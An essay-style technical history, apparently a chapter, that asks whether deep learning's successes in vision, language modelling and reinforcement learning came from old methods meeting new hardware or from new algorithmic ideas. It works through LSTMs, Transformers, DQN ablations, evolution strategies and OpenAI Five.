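Perhaps neural networks won because they happened to suit the available chips. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it fits the hardware and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep neural networks, which lacked suitable hardware for decades before they succeeded. Training them consists largely of multiplying tables of numbers. Ordinary processors do this much less well than graphics cards, because all the data has to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. She cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to learn to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

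She similarly argues that the rule-based approach was popular partly because of the software and hardware available. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited systems of logical rules but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Much of the special AI hardware of the 1980s also favoured logic programs.

Hardware affected which methods researchers tried. Steinkraus and colleagues chose neural networks over the alternatives in 2005 partly to limit memory traffic. Fisher vectors also required reading a lot of data, since a long one takes up about 2 megabytes, ten times as much as a colour image 256 pixels square. A convolutional network starts from the pixels and recalculates its features on every pass, so it does more arithmetic but reads much less data, which suits a graphics card.

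The hardware lottery explains the other results less well. The random-unit version of a kernel method also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and it ran faster per pass than a deep network on the same graphics card, but it still did much worse than convolutional networks on photographs. Hooker also writes that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with multiple layers on ordinary processors, which is too strong. LeCun's networks were reading cheques in the 1990s, and Hinton and colleagues trained their 2006 network on an ordinary processor.

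A method's fit with cheap hardware can be a real advantage as well as luck, since a method that can use the fastest-growing resource will keep improving. Deep learning was lucky that video games had made hardware for its kind of arithmetic cheap. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

Her argument is stronger for the period after 2012, when companies began to design chips specifically for neural networks. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics cards and Google's TPU chips, so a researcher who tested them on those chips might wrongly conclude that the idea was bad.

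### Learning the features

A method could benefit from scale only if it could handle a lot of data, which exact kernel methods could not. N-gram models and Fisher vectors could handle large datasets, but they still fell behind neural networks. On photographs, the methods that fell behind had fixed or random features, and training on labels changed only how they weighted those features. More images could improve the weights but could not make the program measure anything new. A convolutional network adjusts the features themselves to reduce its errors on the labelled images.

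The Google project that Hooker mentions helps to test this explanation. Its nine-layer network used 16,000 processor cores and learned its features from images without labels, but it did worse than hand-designed Fisher vectors on a task with 10,000 ImageNet categories. Sánchez and colleagues report that the network classified 19.2 per cent of images correctly, compared with 21.9 per cent for Fisher vectors, even though the network's figure used a more generous way of averaging. A version of AlexNet, which learned its features from the labels, reached 32.6 per cent by the more generous measure. In *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification*, Simonyan and Vedaldi made Fisher vectors more like deep networks by stacking them in several layers, and got significantly better results than with the standard version.

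But learned features were not always decisive. Fully connected networks also learn their features, but they only tied with kernel methods on CIFAR-10, so convolution must have contributed a lot on photographs. In speech, the kernel method could do well with random units partly because specialists had already designed good measurements of the sound and, on three of the four collections, adapted them to each speaker.

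The success of neural networks on photographs depended on two algorithmic innovations, learning features with backpropagation and sharing weights through convolution, so compute and data would not have produced it with just any method. But both innovations date from the 1980s, so the failure of the rival methods is not evidence that the revival needed the newer ideas of 2006 to 2012. That failure is also consistent with the view that the right old method only needed faster computers and more labelled images.

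## Language and translation: recurrent networks after 2012

The first network to do well on text after 2012 was also an old design, so text offers a second test of the two explanations. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published this network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), in 1997. Between 2013 and 2016, researchers built larger LSTMs that set records in language modelling and became competitive in translation. In 2017 a new design, the Transformer, overtook the LSTM, partly because the Transformer made better use of GPUs.

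### How an LSTM remembers

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called its state, that depends on everything it has read so far. In the basic version, the state after word *t* is

*h*ₜ = σ(*Wx*ₜ + *Uh*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is a list of numbers that represents the word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state, *W* and *U* are tables of weights, and σ is the logistic function. The network uses the same weights at every word. Backpropagation treats each step as a layer, so a sentence of 30 words makes a network 30 layers deep, and the error signal vanishes on its way back to the early words.

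An LSTM has a second list of numbers, the cell *c*, which it updates mainly by addition. At each word it calculates three gates, some proposed new content, and then the new cell and state:

- Forget gate: *f*ₜ = σ(*W*₁*x*ₜ + *U*₁*h*ₜ₋₁)
- Input gate: *i*ₜ = σ(*W*₂*x*ₜ + *U*₂*h*ₜ₋₁)
- Output gate: *o*ₜ = σ(*W*₃*x*ₜ + *U*₃*h*ₜ₋₁)
- New content: *n*ₜ = tanh(*W*₄*x*ₜ + *U*₄*h*ₜ₋₁)
- Cell: *c*ₜ = *f*ₜ*c*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*n*ₜ
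- State: *h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*c*ₜ)

Every gate value lies between zero and one. When the forget gate is close to one and the input gate is close to zero, the cell keeps its old value. Along the cell, the error signal shrinks at each step only by the factor *f*ₜ, the forget gate's value. If *f*ₜ is 0.99, 37 per cent of the signal survives 100 steps. In a basic recurrent network with weights of one, less than 10⁻⁶⁰ of it would survive.

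The LSTMs of the 2010s differed from the 1997 design. The forget gate was added in 2000, and the original training method only approximated the gradient. In *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013), Graves used the full gradient and limited its size to prevent numerical problems. He admitted that he had used this limit in all his earlier LSTM papers but had forgotten to mention it, so anyone reproducing his results from those papers alone would not have known about it.

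### Larger LSTMs, 2013 to 2016

Graves trained LSTMs to predict the next word or character of a text. The usual measure is perplexity, exp(−average log probability of the correct word). A perplexity of 100 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of newspaper text, his LSTM had a perplexity of 126, while an earlier basic recurrent network had 125. When both networks kept learning from the test text as they read it, the LSTM did better, with 117 against 123. The results on this small dataset alone gave little reason to prefer the LSTM.

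Graves also trained a network with seven layers and 21 million weights on 96 million bytes of Wikipedia. It learned to close brackets and to produce plausible headings and lists, but its text made no sense beyond short phrases. He reported that the network underfitted its training data, a sign that a larger one would do better. He thought that a larger network or more data might make the text more realistic, but wrote that "it seems futile to expect meaningful language" from a machine with no experience of the world. Larger models trained only on text have since produced meaningful language.

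*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used LSTMs to translate from English to French. One LSTM read the English sentence and reduced it to 8,000 numbers, and a second produced the French sentence from them. Each had four layers of 1,000 cells, and together they had 384 million weights. Training on 12 million sentence pairs took about ten days on eight GPUs. It would have taken about a month on one GPU and, by the Swiss group's estimates of relative speed, about 70 years on a processor of the late 1990s.

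The training method was old-fashioned, with plain gradient descent and no momentum. The main novelty was to feed in the English words in reverse order. This puts the first English words next to the first French ones, which gives the network some short connections to learn from, although the average distance between matching words stays the same. The results are in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of human translations:

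| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| One pair of LSTMs, normal word order | 26.2 |
| One pair of LSTMs, reversed English | 30.6 |
| Five pairs combined, reversed English | 34.8 |
| Phrase-based system, which combines translations of short phrases | 33.3 |
| Best system of 2014 | 37.0 |

The LSTMs needed both reversed word order and more computation to beat the phrase-based system. Reversing the words added 4.4 points with no extra computation, while combining five networks added 4.2 points but required five times the training. If combining networks had helped just as much with normal word order, the score would have been about 30.4, below that of the phrase-based system.

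Reversal worked around a deeper problem. The first LSTM has to fit a sentence of any length into a fixed number of values. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio removed this bottleneck in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) with a method now called attention. Before producing each French word, their network gives every English word a weight and takes a weighted average of the states at those words. They reported performance comparable to the best phrase-based system, although Sutskever and colleagues list the network's score on the full test set as only 28.5. Attention was a new idea, and at first it was added to recurrent networks.

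The clearest evidence that LSTMs benefited from size comes from *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), which used a benchmark of about 0.8 billion words released by Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013). The best earlier single model on that benchmark, which combined a basic recurrent network with word counts, had a perplexity of 51.3.

| Network | Perplexity |
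|---|---|
| LSTM, 512 units | 54.1 |
| LSTM, 1,024 units | 48.2 |
| LSTM, 2,048 units | 43.7 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, no dropout | 37.9 |
| LSTM, 8,192 units, with dropout | 32.2 |
| Two layers of 8,192 units | 30.6 |
| The same, with words read letter by letter | 30.0 |

Enlarging a single-layer LSTM from 512 to 8,192 units, with dropout in both cases, lowered perplexity by 22 points. Dropout lowered perplexity by about 6 points in the largest single-layer network. Replacing the LSTM with a basic recurrent network of similar size raised perplexity by about 5 points, so the LSTM, an idea from 1997, helped roughly as much as dropout and much less than size. The smallest LSTM would not have beaten the earlier record.

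The large networks also depended on ways of saving computation. The vocabulary had 793,471 words, and calculating a probability for each at every step would have been far too slow. During training, the program instead compared the correct word with 8,192 randomly chosen ones, which cut the arithmetic in the output layer about a hundredfold. This method, importance sampling, dates from 2003. Another technique, from 2014, kept the weight tables small by compressing the state between steps. Even so, the best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs. On this benchmark, the old design needed more powerful hardware to succeed, and several modest ideas reduced the computation required.

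### New designs and better tuning

Researchers were also proposing replacements for the LSTM, with apparently better results. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that some of the difference came from settings such as step size and dropout. They compared the LSTM with two designs from 2016, the recurrent highway network and a cell that a program had found by automated search. For each design, they let software search for the best settings. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank for networks with 24 to 28 million weights:

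| Design | Published by 2016 | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| Cell found by automated search | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first. Its lead is probably real, because Melis and colleagues estimate that a difference of 1.0 is larger than chance would explain. On a second collection of text, about twice the size, the LSTM led by 4 points. On a third, which the networks predicted letter by letter, it tied with the highway network. Neither matched the best published highway network there, probably because Melis and colleagues trained theirs for only about a tenth as long. They concluded that the three designs have similar capacity and differ mainly in how easy they are to train and how well researchers control overfitting.

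Some of the apparent progress in architecture therefore came from better tuning, as Wightman and colleagues later found for image networks. But the tuned LSTM also contained newer ideas. Its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 64.5 without a form of dropout from 2016 that switches off the same units throughout a sequence, and to 63.2 without a shared table of word representations for input and output. The tuning also took a lot of computing power, with about 1,500 training runs needed to find the settings for one LSTM. A laboratory that could do only a few runs could easily have concluded that the LSTM was obsolete when it was just badly tuned.

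This comparison covered only recurrent networks on small datasets. The design that replaced the LSTM appeared in the same year and was not recurrent.

### The Transformer

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept attention and removed the recurrence. In their Transformer, each word produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The program compares a word's query with the key of every word by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values. For all words at once, this is

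Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables with one row per word, *d* is the length of a key, and softmax is the step that turns scores into weights. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with the length of the lists, because a sum of *d* independent products with a variance of one has a variance of *d*. Since attention ignores word order, the network adds numbers that encode each word's position.

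An LSTM has to process a 1,000-word text one word at a time, because its state at each word depends on its state at the previous one, while a Transformer layer can process all 1,000 words at once. During training, this includes the words the model is learning to predict, because the correct text is already available and the program can hide later words from earlier positions. A Transformer still has to generate new text one word at a time.

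A GPU is fast only when it has many independent calculations to do. Researchers can give it enough by training an LSTM on many sentences together, but memory limits how many long texts will fit. An LSTM also multiplies its weights by only one word per text at each step, whereas a Transformer multiplies its weights by all the words at once. *ParallelFlow* (2025) notes that calculating a simplified kind of attention step by step takes fewer operations than calculating it all at once, but is often slower on a GPU.

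The price of full attention is that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains. A text of 1,000 words needs a million comparisons. For single sentences this hardly matters, and the translation results were clearly better:

| System | English to German, BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
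| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Small Transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large Transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The large Transformer beat the recurrent system by 3.8 points with the same compute, and the small one beat it by 2.7 points with a seventh as much. By the usual definition, that makes the Transformer an algorithmic innovation. But Vaswani and colleagues estimated the number of operations from training time and the speed of the chips, so a design that leaves a GPU partly idle appears to use more compute than it does. Some of the Transformer's advantage in the table may come from using the hardware better.

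Parallel processing cannot be the whole explanation, because the convolutional system could also process all words at once, and the small Transformer beat it with a third of the compute. Vaswani and colleagues point out that attention connects any two words directly, while a signal in a recurrent network has to pass through every word in between and a convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant words.

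The Transformer therefore fits both explanations. Handling all the words together saves no time on a processor that does one operation at a time, so this part of the idea was worth much less before GPUs. But without it, researchers would have found it harder to use the computing power that became available after 2017. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, argues that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers made a huge difference and that the difference grows with scale.

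### Bringing recurrence back

Recurrent networks still have an advantage on long texts, because the computation they need grows only in proportion to the length. Several groups have tried to revive them by changing the part that forces them to process a text one step at a time.

Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, made the most drastic cuts. In their "minLSTM", the gates and the new content depend only on the current word and no longer on the previous state. They also removed the output gate and both tanh functions, which leaves

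*h*ₜ = *f*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*n*ₜ.

The program can now calculate every *f*ₜ, *i*ₜ and *n*ₜ in advance. It can also merge neighbouring steps. If *h*₁ = *a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁ and *h*₂ = *a*₂*h*₁ + *b*₂, then *h*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂), which has the same form as a single step. By merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, the program can process 4,096 words in 12 rounds. At that length, this method, called a parallel scan, made a training step 1,361 times as fast as an ordinary LSTM's. However, Feng and colleagues wrote both versions in plain code, and the standard software for LSTMs is much better optimised than theirs.

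A single layer of minLSTM reproduced selected items from a list with only 38 per cent accuracy, but three layers reached 96 per cent, so depth can partly replace the missing connections. On the works of Shakespeare, minLSTM predicted characters about as well as a Transformer. That is a very small test, and Feng and colleagues say they could not run larger ones because their GPUs had only 16 gigabytes of memory. They did not compare minLSTM's accuracy with the original LSTM's on this task, so the result is little evidence of how good the 1997 design was.

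Hochreiter's own group asked how far LSTMs would get with billions of weights. Its answer, *xLSTM* (2024), introduced two new cells, one of which can process a whole text in parallel. This cell, the mLSTM, replaces the list *c* with a square table *C*:

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ*C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ*v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ.

The memory stores a value *v*ₜ under a key *k*ₜ and later retrieves it with a query, much as attention does. The forget and input gates remain, but they use exponential functions and ignore the previous state. For a layer of width *d*, the memory holds *d*² + *d* numbers, according to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026).

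*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 380 training runs of xLSTM networks, built entirely from mLSTM cells, with 292 runs of a standard Transformer. The networks had 80 million to 7 billion weights and were trained on up to 2 trillion tokens. xLSTM predicted text better at every compute budget. Its memory takes less compute, which leaves more of the budget for a larger network. This is by far the largest test of a design descended from the LSTM, but it measured only prediction error. Both kinds of network also used a training recipe developed for xLSTM, and experience with ResNet-50 and vision transformers suggests this could have favoured xLSTM.

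The network that Beck and colleagues scaled up has the gates and additive memory of an LSTM, but not the feedback from the previous state into the gates. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) kept that feedback and still computed the states in parallel. Their method starts with a guess for all the states, replaces each step with a linear approximation near the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three rounds were enough for their networks. The method ran up to 665 times as fast as a simple step-by-step program, and they used it to train LSTMs with 7 billion weights that predicted text about as well as Transformers of similar size.

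Danieli and colleagues also altered these LSTMs. Full weight tables would have required far too much computation, so they simplified the tables so that each unit received feedback only from itself. They also merged the forget and input gates. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, object that the simplified tables make the network much less expressive, and that working through the text in order may be faster if the repeated approximation needs many rounds.

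Mishra and colleagues write that standard LSTMs still do much worse than Transformers at language modelling, and they attribute this to the LSTM's small state. An LSTM layer with 1,000 cells has about 4 million feedback weights. A matrix memory of the same width holds a million numbers. An ordinary LSTM would need a million cells to hold as many, and therefore about 4 trillion feedback weights, which makes enlarging it impractical.

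Their own network combines a table-shaped memory with nonlinear feedback, which helps with tasks such as tracking objects as they change places. Because it cannot process a text in parallel, they also tried using it for only one layer of a larger network, which gave most of the benefit. In their largest tests, on networks with 7 billion weights, they combined recurrent layers with ordinary attention because recurrent networks still have trouble retrieving details from much earlier in a text.

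## Reinforcement learning after 2012

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and collecting rewards, such as points in a game, without being told the correct action. Deep networks became widely used in the field soon after AlexNet, but the best-known early success dates from 1992. The field is a useful test of the two explanations because a game simulator can supply as much experience as the computer has time to play, so a shortage of data matters much less.

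### Learning from reward

A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. One solution is to train a network to estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward the program can expect if it takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, changes the weights after each step by

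Δ*w* = α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]∇*Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, "max" takes the best action available there, and α is a small step size. The program moves its old estimate towards a target that it calculates partly from its own next estimate.

Unlike an image label, this target changes when the weights change, so updates can make errors grow. Suppose a program has a single weight *w* and values one position at *w* and the next at 2*w*. No reward ever comes, so both values should be zero. With γ at 0.99 and α at 0.1, each update from the first position adds 0.1 × (0.99 × 2*w* − *w*) = 0.098*w* to the weight. A hundred such updates multiply the error by more than 11,000, and a faster computer would only make this happen sooner.

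Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The program plays a game, gets a total reward *R*, and changes its weights by α*R*∇log *p*(*a*) for each action *a* it took, which makes the actions in high-scoring games more likely. These updates are noisy because most of the actions in a long game had little effect on the score.

### TD-Gammon

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) described a network with one hidden layer that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, the program adjusted its earlier estimates of the outcome towards its newest estimate, and at the end of the game it adjusted them towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units whose only input was the raw board position reached a strong intermediate level, equal to Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded games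 between experts. With hand-designed features added, TD-Gammon came close to the best human players, and a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

Larger networks and more games had both helped substantially, so the method seemed ready to scale. But *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reports that early attempts to repeat the success in backgammon with chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers decided backgammon was a special case. Others showed that Q-learning could diverge when combined with a neural network. Most of the field went back to linear formulas, which had better guarantees of convergence but needed good features. In his lecture *DQN and Atari Games*, Parr (2025) describes 20 years of attempts to combine neural networks with reinforcement learning,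 many of which ended in bad play or weights that grew without limit.

Backgammon suits the method. Tesauro pointed out that the dice lead the program into varied positions and help ensure that even random play eventually ends. Small changes in a position also tend to change the chance of winning only a little, which makes the estimates easier to learn. The network first found simple linear rules, and with these it already played better than a typical human beginner.

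Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested how much the nature of backgammon had contributed to TD-Gammon's success. They trained a network with 3,980 weights without using backpropagation or Tesauro's learning rule. Their program made small random changes to the weights, played the altered network against the current one, and moved the current weights 5 per cent of the way towards the altered ones if the altered network won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40 per cent of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained. Pollack and Blair concluded that his learning rule had helped but was not essential. Their network was still far weaker than TD-Gammon, so the experiment is better evidence that backgammon is easy to start learning than that the learning rule did not matter.

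### DQN and its ablations

In 2013, Mnih and colleagues at the London company DeepMind returned to the problem, using 1980s video games for the Atari 2600 console. They asked whether two decades of hardware improvements, together with modern networks and scalable algorithms, might produce significant progress. Their deep Q-network, or DQN, was a convolutional network that took in the last four screens and estimated *Q* for each joystick action. It ran on the GPU software that Krizhevsky had written for AlexNet, and the researchers cropped the screen to a square only because that software required it.

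DQN used the same design for all seven games and beat every earlier method on six. In Breakout, it averaged 168 points, compared with 6 for the best earlier learning method and 31 for an expert human. It did much worse than the human in games that require planning further ahead, such as Seaquest, where it scored 1,705 and the human 28,010.

The network learned stably because it used experience replay, a method Long-Ji Lin had described by 1993. Experience replay stores past steps and trains on a random sample of them. DQN kept the last million steps and drew 32 at a time. Training on steps in order is less stable because consecutive screens are nearly identical and the program's current policy determines which screens come next. If the policy favors moving left, for example, the network trains mostly on situations on the left side of the screen.

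In 2015, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues added a target network to DQN in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The target network is a copy of the weights, *w*⁻, that the program refreshes only at intervals. The program uses it to calculate the target *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′; *w*⁻). Without this copy, an update that raises the estimate for one state often raises the estimate for the next state too, and therefore the target. The improved DQN beat the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 of 49 games, and reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's score on 29. It trained on about 38 days of play for each game.

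The researchers also trained versions without replay, without the target network, and without either. For each version they tried three step sizes, trained for 10 million frames and kept the best score. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, lists the results:

| Game | Linear formula, both ideas | Deep network, neither idea | Target network only | Replay only | Deep network, both ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
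| Breakout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 62 | 29 | 141 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 2,345 | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,102 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 656 | 275 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 301 | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

With the network and the number of frames held fixed, adding the two ideas multiplied the score by between 3.6 and more than 100, depending on the game. No single component of AlexNet had this large an effect in its ablations. In every game, the two ideas together also added more than the sum of their separate gains. Measured by Shapley value, replay accounts for 87 per cent of the joint gain in Breakout but only 47 per cent in Seaquest.

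Programs that used a linear formula sometimes beat a plain deep network, as Brunskill remarks, but they also had replay and a target network, which the plain deep network lacked. In Breakout, the linear program with replay and a target network scored 3, the deep network without them also scored 3, and the deep network with both scored 317. Someone who had tried only the deep network, or only the other two ideas, would have seen no reason to continue.

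The target network needs memory for a second set of weights but does not double the computing time, so it is almost purely an algorithmic innovation. Replay depends more on hardware. A million screens of 84 by 84 pixels, at one byte per pixel, fill about 7 gigabytes. An ordinary computer of 1993 could hold far less than that in memory, so Lin's idea, though already available, could not have been used at this size.

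The ablations do not show whether plain Q-learning would have caught up with much more training. That seems doubtful where its estimates diverge. But replay and target networks did not rule out divergence either, and Parr stresses that DQN still had no guarantee of stability.

### Evolution strategies

Researchers at OpenAI soon showed that a much cruder method could do well if it ran on enough processors. Evolution strategies, which date from the 1960s, resemble Pollack and Blair's procedure. The program makes *n* altered copies of a network by adding random noise ε₁, ε₂ and so on to its weights θ, lets each copy play, and records its score *F*. It then moves the weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

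θ(new) = θ + (α/*n*σ) Σ *F*ᵢεᵢ,

where σ is the size of the noise. This requires no backpropagation through the network and no estimate of future rewards.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, ran the method on up to 1,440 processor cores. Computers that share the work of a policy gradient method normally have to exchange whole gradients, which contain one number for every weight. With evolution strategies, each computer had the others' random seeds and could reconstruct their noise, so they exchanged only their scores. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on 18 cores and 10 minutes on 1,440. The total work rose only from about 200 to 240 core-hours, so training sped up almost in proportion to the number of cores.

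Salimans and colleagues trained evolution strategies on Atari using 720 processors for about an hour per game. Compared with A3C, a leading method of 2016 that had trained for a day, evolution strategies did better on 23 games and worse on 28, with about the same amount of neural network computation. They needed about three times as many frames, but each frame took less arithmetic because they did not use backpropagation. The results varied widely between games. Evolution strategies scored 11,200 in Kangaroo, where A3C scored 106, but only 9.5 in Breakout, where A3C scored 552.

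This old method also needed a newer idea. With DeepMind's standard network, many of the altered copies always chose the same action, whatever was on the screen, so their scores contained little information. Salimans and colleagues fixed this with virtual batch normalisation, a 2016 technique that rescales the signals inside the network using a fixed set of example images. They found the method brittle without this and similar changes. Its work could be spread over many machines extremely well, but it did not perform better than A3C for the same amount of computation.

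"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" gave a reason to expect evolution strategies to do well in long games. The noise in a simple policy gradient grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions, whereas the noise in evolution strategies does not depend on how many actions there are. OpenAI's next large experiment involved very long games but used policy gradients.

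### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a video game between two teams of five players. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's program made about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. OpenAI (2018) wrote that reinforcement learning researchers, including its own, had generally believed that tasks this long would require fundamentally new methods, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into smaller ones.

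OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, by scaling up an existing method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO is a policy gradient method from 2017 that limits how far each update can change a program's behaviour. OpenAI Five used an LSTM to keep track of the game and learned entirely by playing against itself and its past versions. In June 2018 it was training on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores, and played the equivalent of 180 years of games every day. The team raised the discount factor, γ, to 0.9997. At 7.5 decisions a second, this meant that a reward about five minutes away counted half as much as an immediate one. In the original PPO experiments, the longest delay at which a reward still counted half as much was half a second. OpenAI reported that the program had learned long-term planning "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations".

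*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the final system, which had 159 million weights and trained over ten months. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations, roughly 200,000 times as many as AlexNet needed. In April 2019 the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, though its opponents abandoned 3,140 of those.

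Berner and colleagues also tested whether the program could use a long horizon. They took a skilled version that valued rewards over a horizon of three minutes and continued training it with longer horizons. Its win rate against the original kept rising up to the longest horizons they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes, although by less each time. This is one of the field's clearest cases of researchers blaming a missing idea for a problem that scale solved.

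The method needed more than scale, however. The team had also considered Q-learning and evolution strategies, and PPO was the first to show any progress. The researchers used their knowledge of the game to choose reward signals such as kills and resources gained. In an earlier one-against-one version, rewarding only wins and losses made training about ten times slower. The program bought items by following hand-written rules, and it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

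Knowing the right settings in advance also saved a lot of computation. The team had changed the program and its training more than 20 times during the ten months, carrying over the weights each time. It then trained a new network from scratch with the final settings. This run used 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original amount, and the new network won over 98 per cent of its games against the old one. Not all of the saving was algorithmic, because the first run used some of its computation to adapt to changes in the game. But the team could not have started with the smaller run, because it learned the settings from the larger one.

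More hardware brought diminishing returns too. Processing eight times as much experience in each update made early training only about 2.5 times as fast, though Berner and colleagues did not retune the step size for each amount of experience. When the team expanded training to 25 characters, the system's play with the new ones reached only about the 95th percentile of human players before the final matches. OpenAI could not tell whether the network was too small, the training matches were badly chosen or the new characters needed more training time.

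### Old methods revived since 2024

DQN led to a long series of refinements. *Rainbow* (2017) combined six of them and set a new Atari record. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) instead removed replay and the target network. The resulting method, PQN, uses layer normalisation and gathers experience from many copies of the game at once. It performed about as well as *Rainbow* on Atari and trained up to 50 times as fast as DQN. The paper also proves that this kind of normalisation can guarantee that training converges.

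DQN's two famous ideas were therefore replaceable, much as pretraining had been in vision. In both cases the problem was real, and computing power alone did not remove it. Parallel games do one of replay's jobs, because experience from many games is less repetitive than consecutive screens from one, and this part of the solution does use hardware. Layer normalisation, another part, is a new idea that adds little arithmetic. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024) reports success with a method that uses even fewer resources, in which the program learns from each piece of experience as it arrives and then discards it.

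Network size had received less attention. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) reports that most recent reinforcement learning papers used networks with two to five layers. Wang and Bortkiewicz trained networks with up to 1,024 layers on simulated tasks in which a robot had to reach a specified goal without learning from rewards or human demonstrations. Performance improved 2- to 50-fold, and the deeper networks learned new kinds of movement. This supports the view that researchers had been using networks that were too small. But the experiments used a particular self-supervised algorithm and design choices meant to make it scale, so the same depth might not help an ordinary DQN.

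Evolution strategies have also returned at a larger scale. In theory, the number of steps they need can grow in proportion to the number of weights, which seemed to rule out large networks. Salimans and colleagues argued in 2017 that the difficulty of the task matters more. For example, duplicating every input to a simple linear model doubles the number of weights but doesn't make the problem harder. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights, which they say nobody had done before. They present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning for fine-tuning. The models had already learned language by backpropagation, so the result is not evidence that evolution strategies could train one from scratch.

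### What unlimited experience changes

Vision researchers had to wait for ImageNet, but Tesauro could already generate as many backgammon games as his computing time allowed. A shortage of data therefore cannot explain the two decades between TD-Gammon and DQN, though limited computing power can explain much of the delay. DQN's 2013 network needs about 3 million multiplications to process one set of screens, and its training took at least 2.5 million updates of 32 examples each. On the 1990s workstation that LeCun describes, training on a single Atari game would have taken more than four years. Mnih and colleagues could do 50,000 updates in about half an hour, a rate at which 2.5 million take about 25 hours.

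Computing power was not enough, though, since the plain method still failed in the 2015 ablations, which ran on modern hardware. As in vision and text, an old method became useful when researchers combined it with faster machines and a few ways of keeping training stable, some of which were also old. Instability did more damage in reinforcement learning, because Q-learning can get worse the longer it runs, whereas a badly initialised image classifier may only learn slowly.

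Plentiful simulation also changed which ideas were useful. DQN used replay to learn from each step many times. OpenAI Five had plenty of fresh games and trained with PPO, which works best on recent play. Using each piece of experience two or three times halved its speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent it from learning to play competently.

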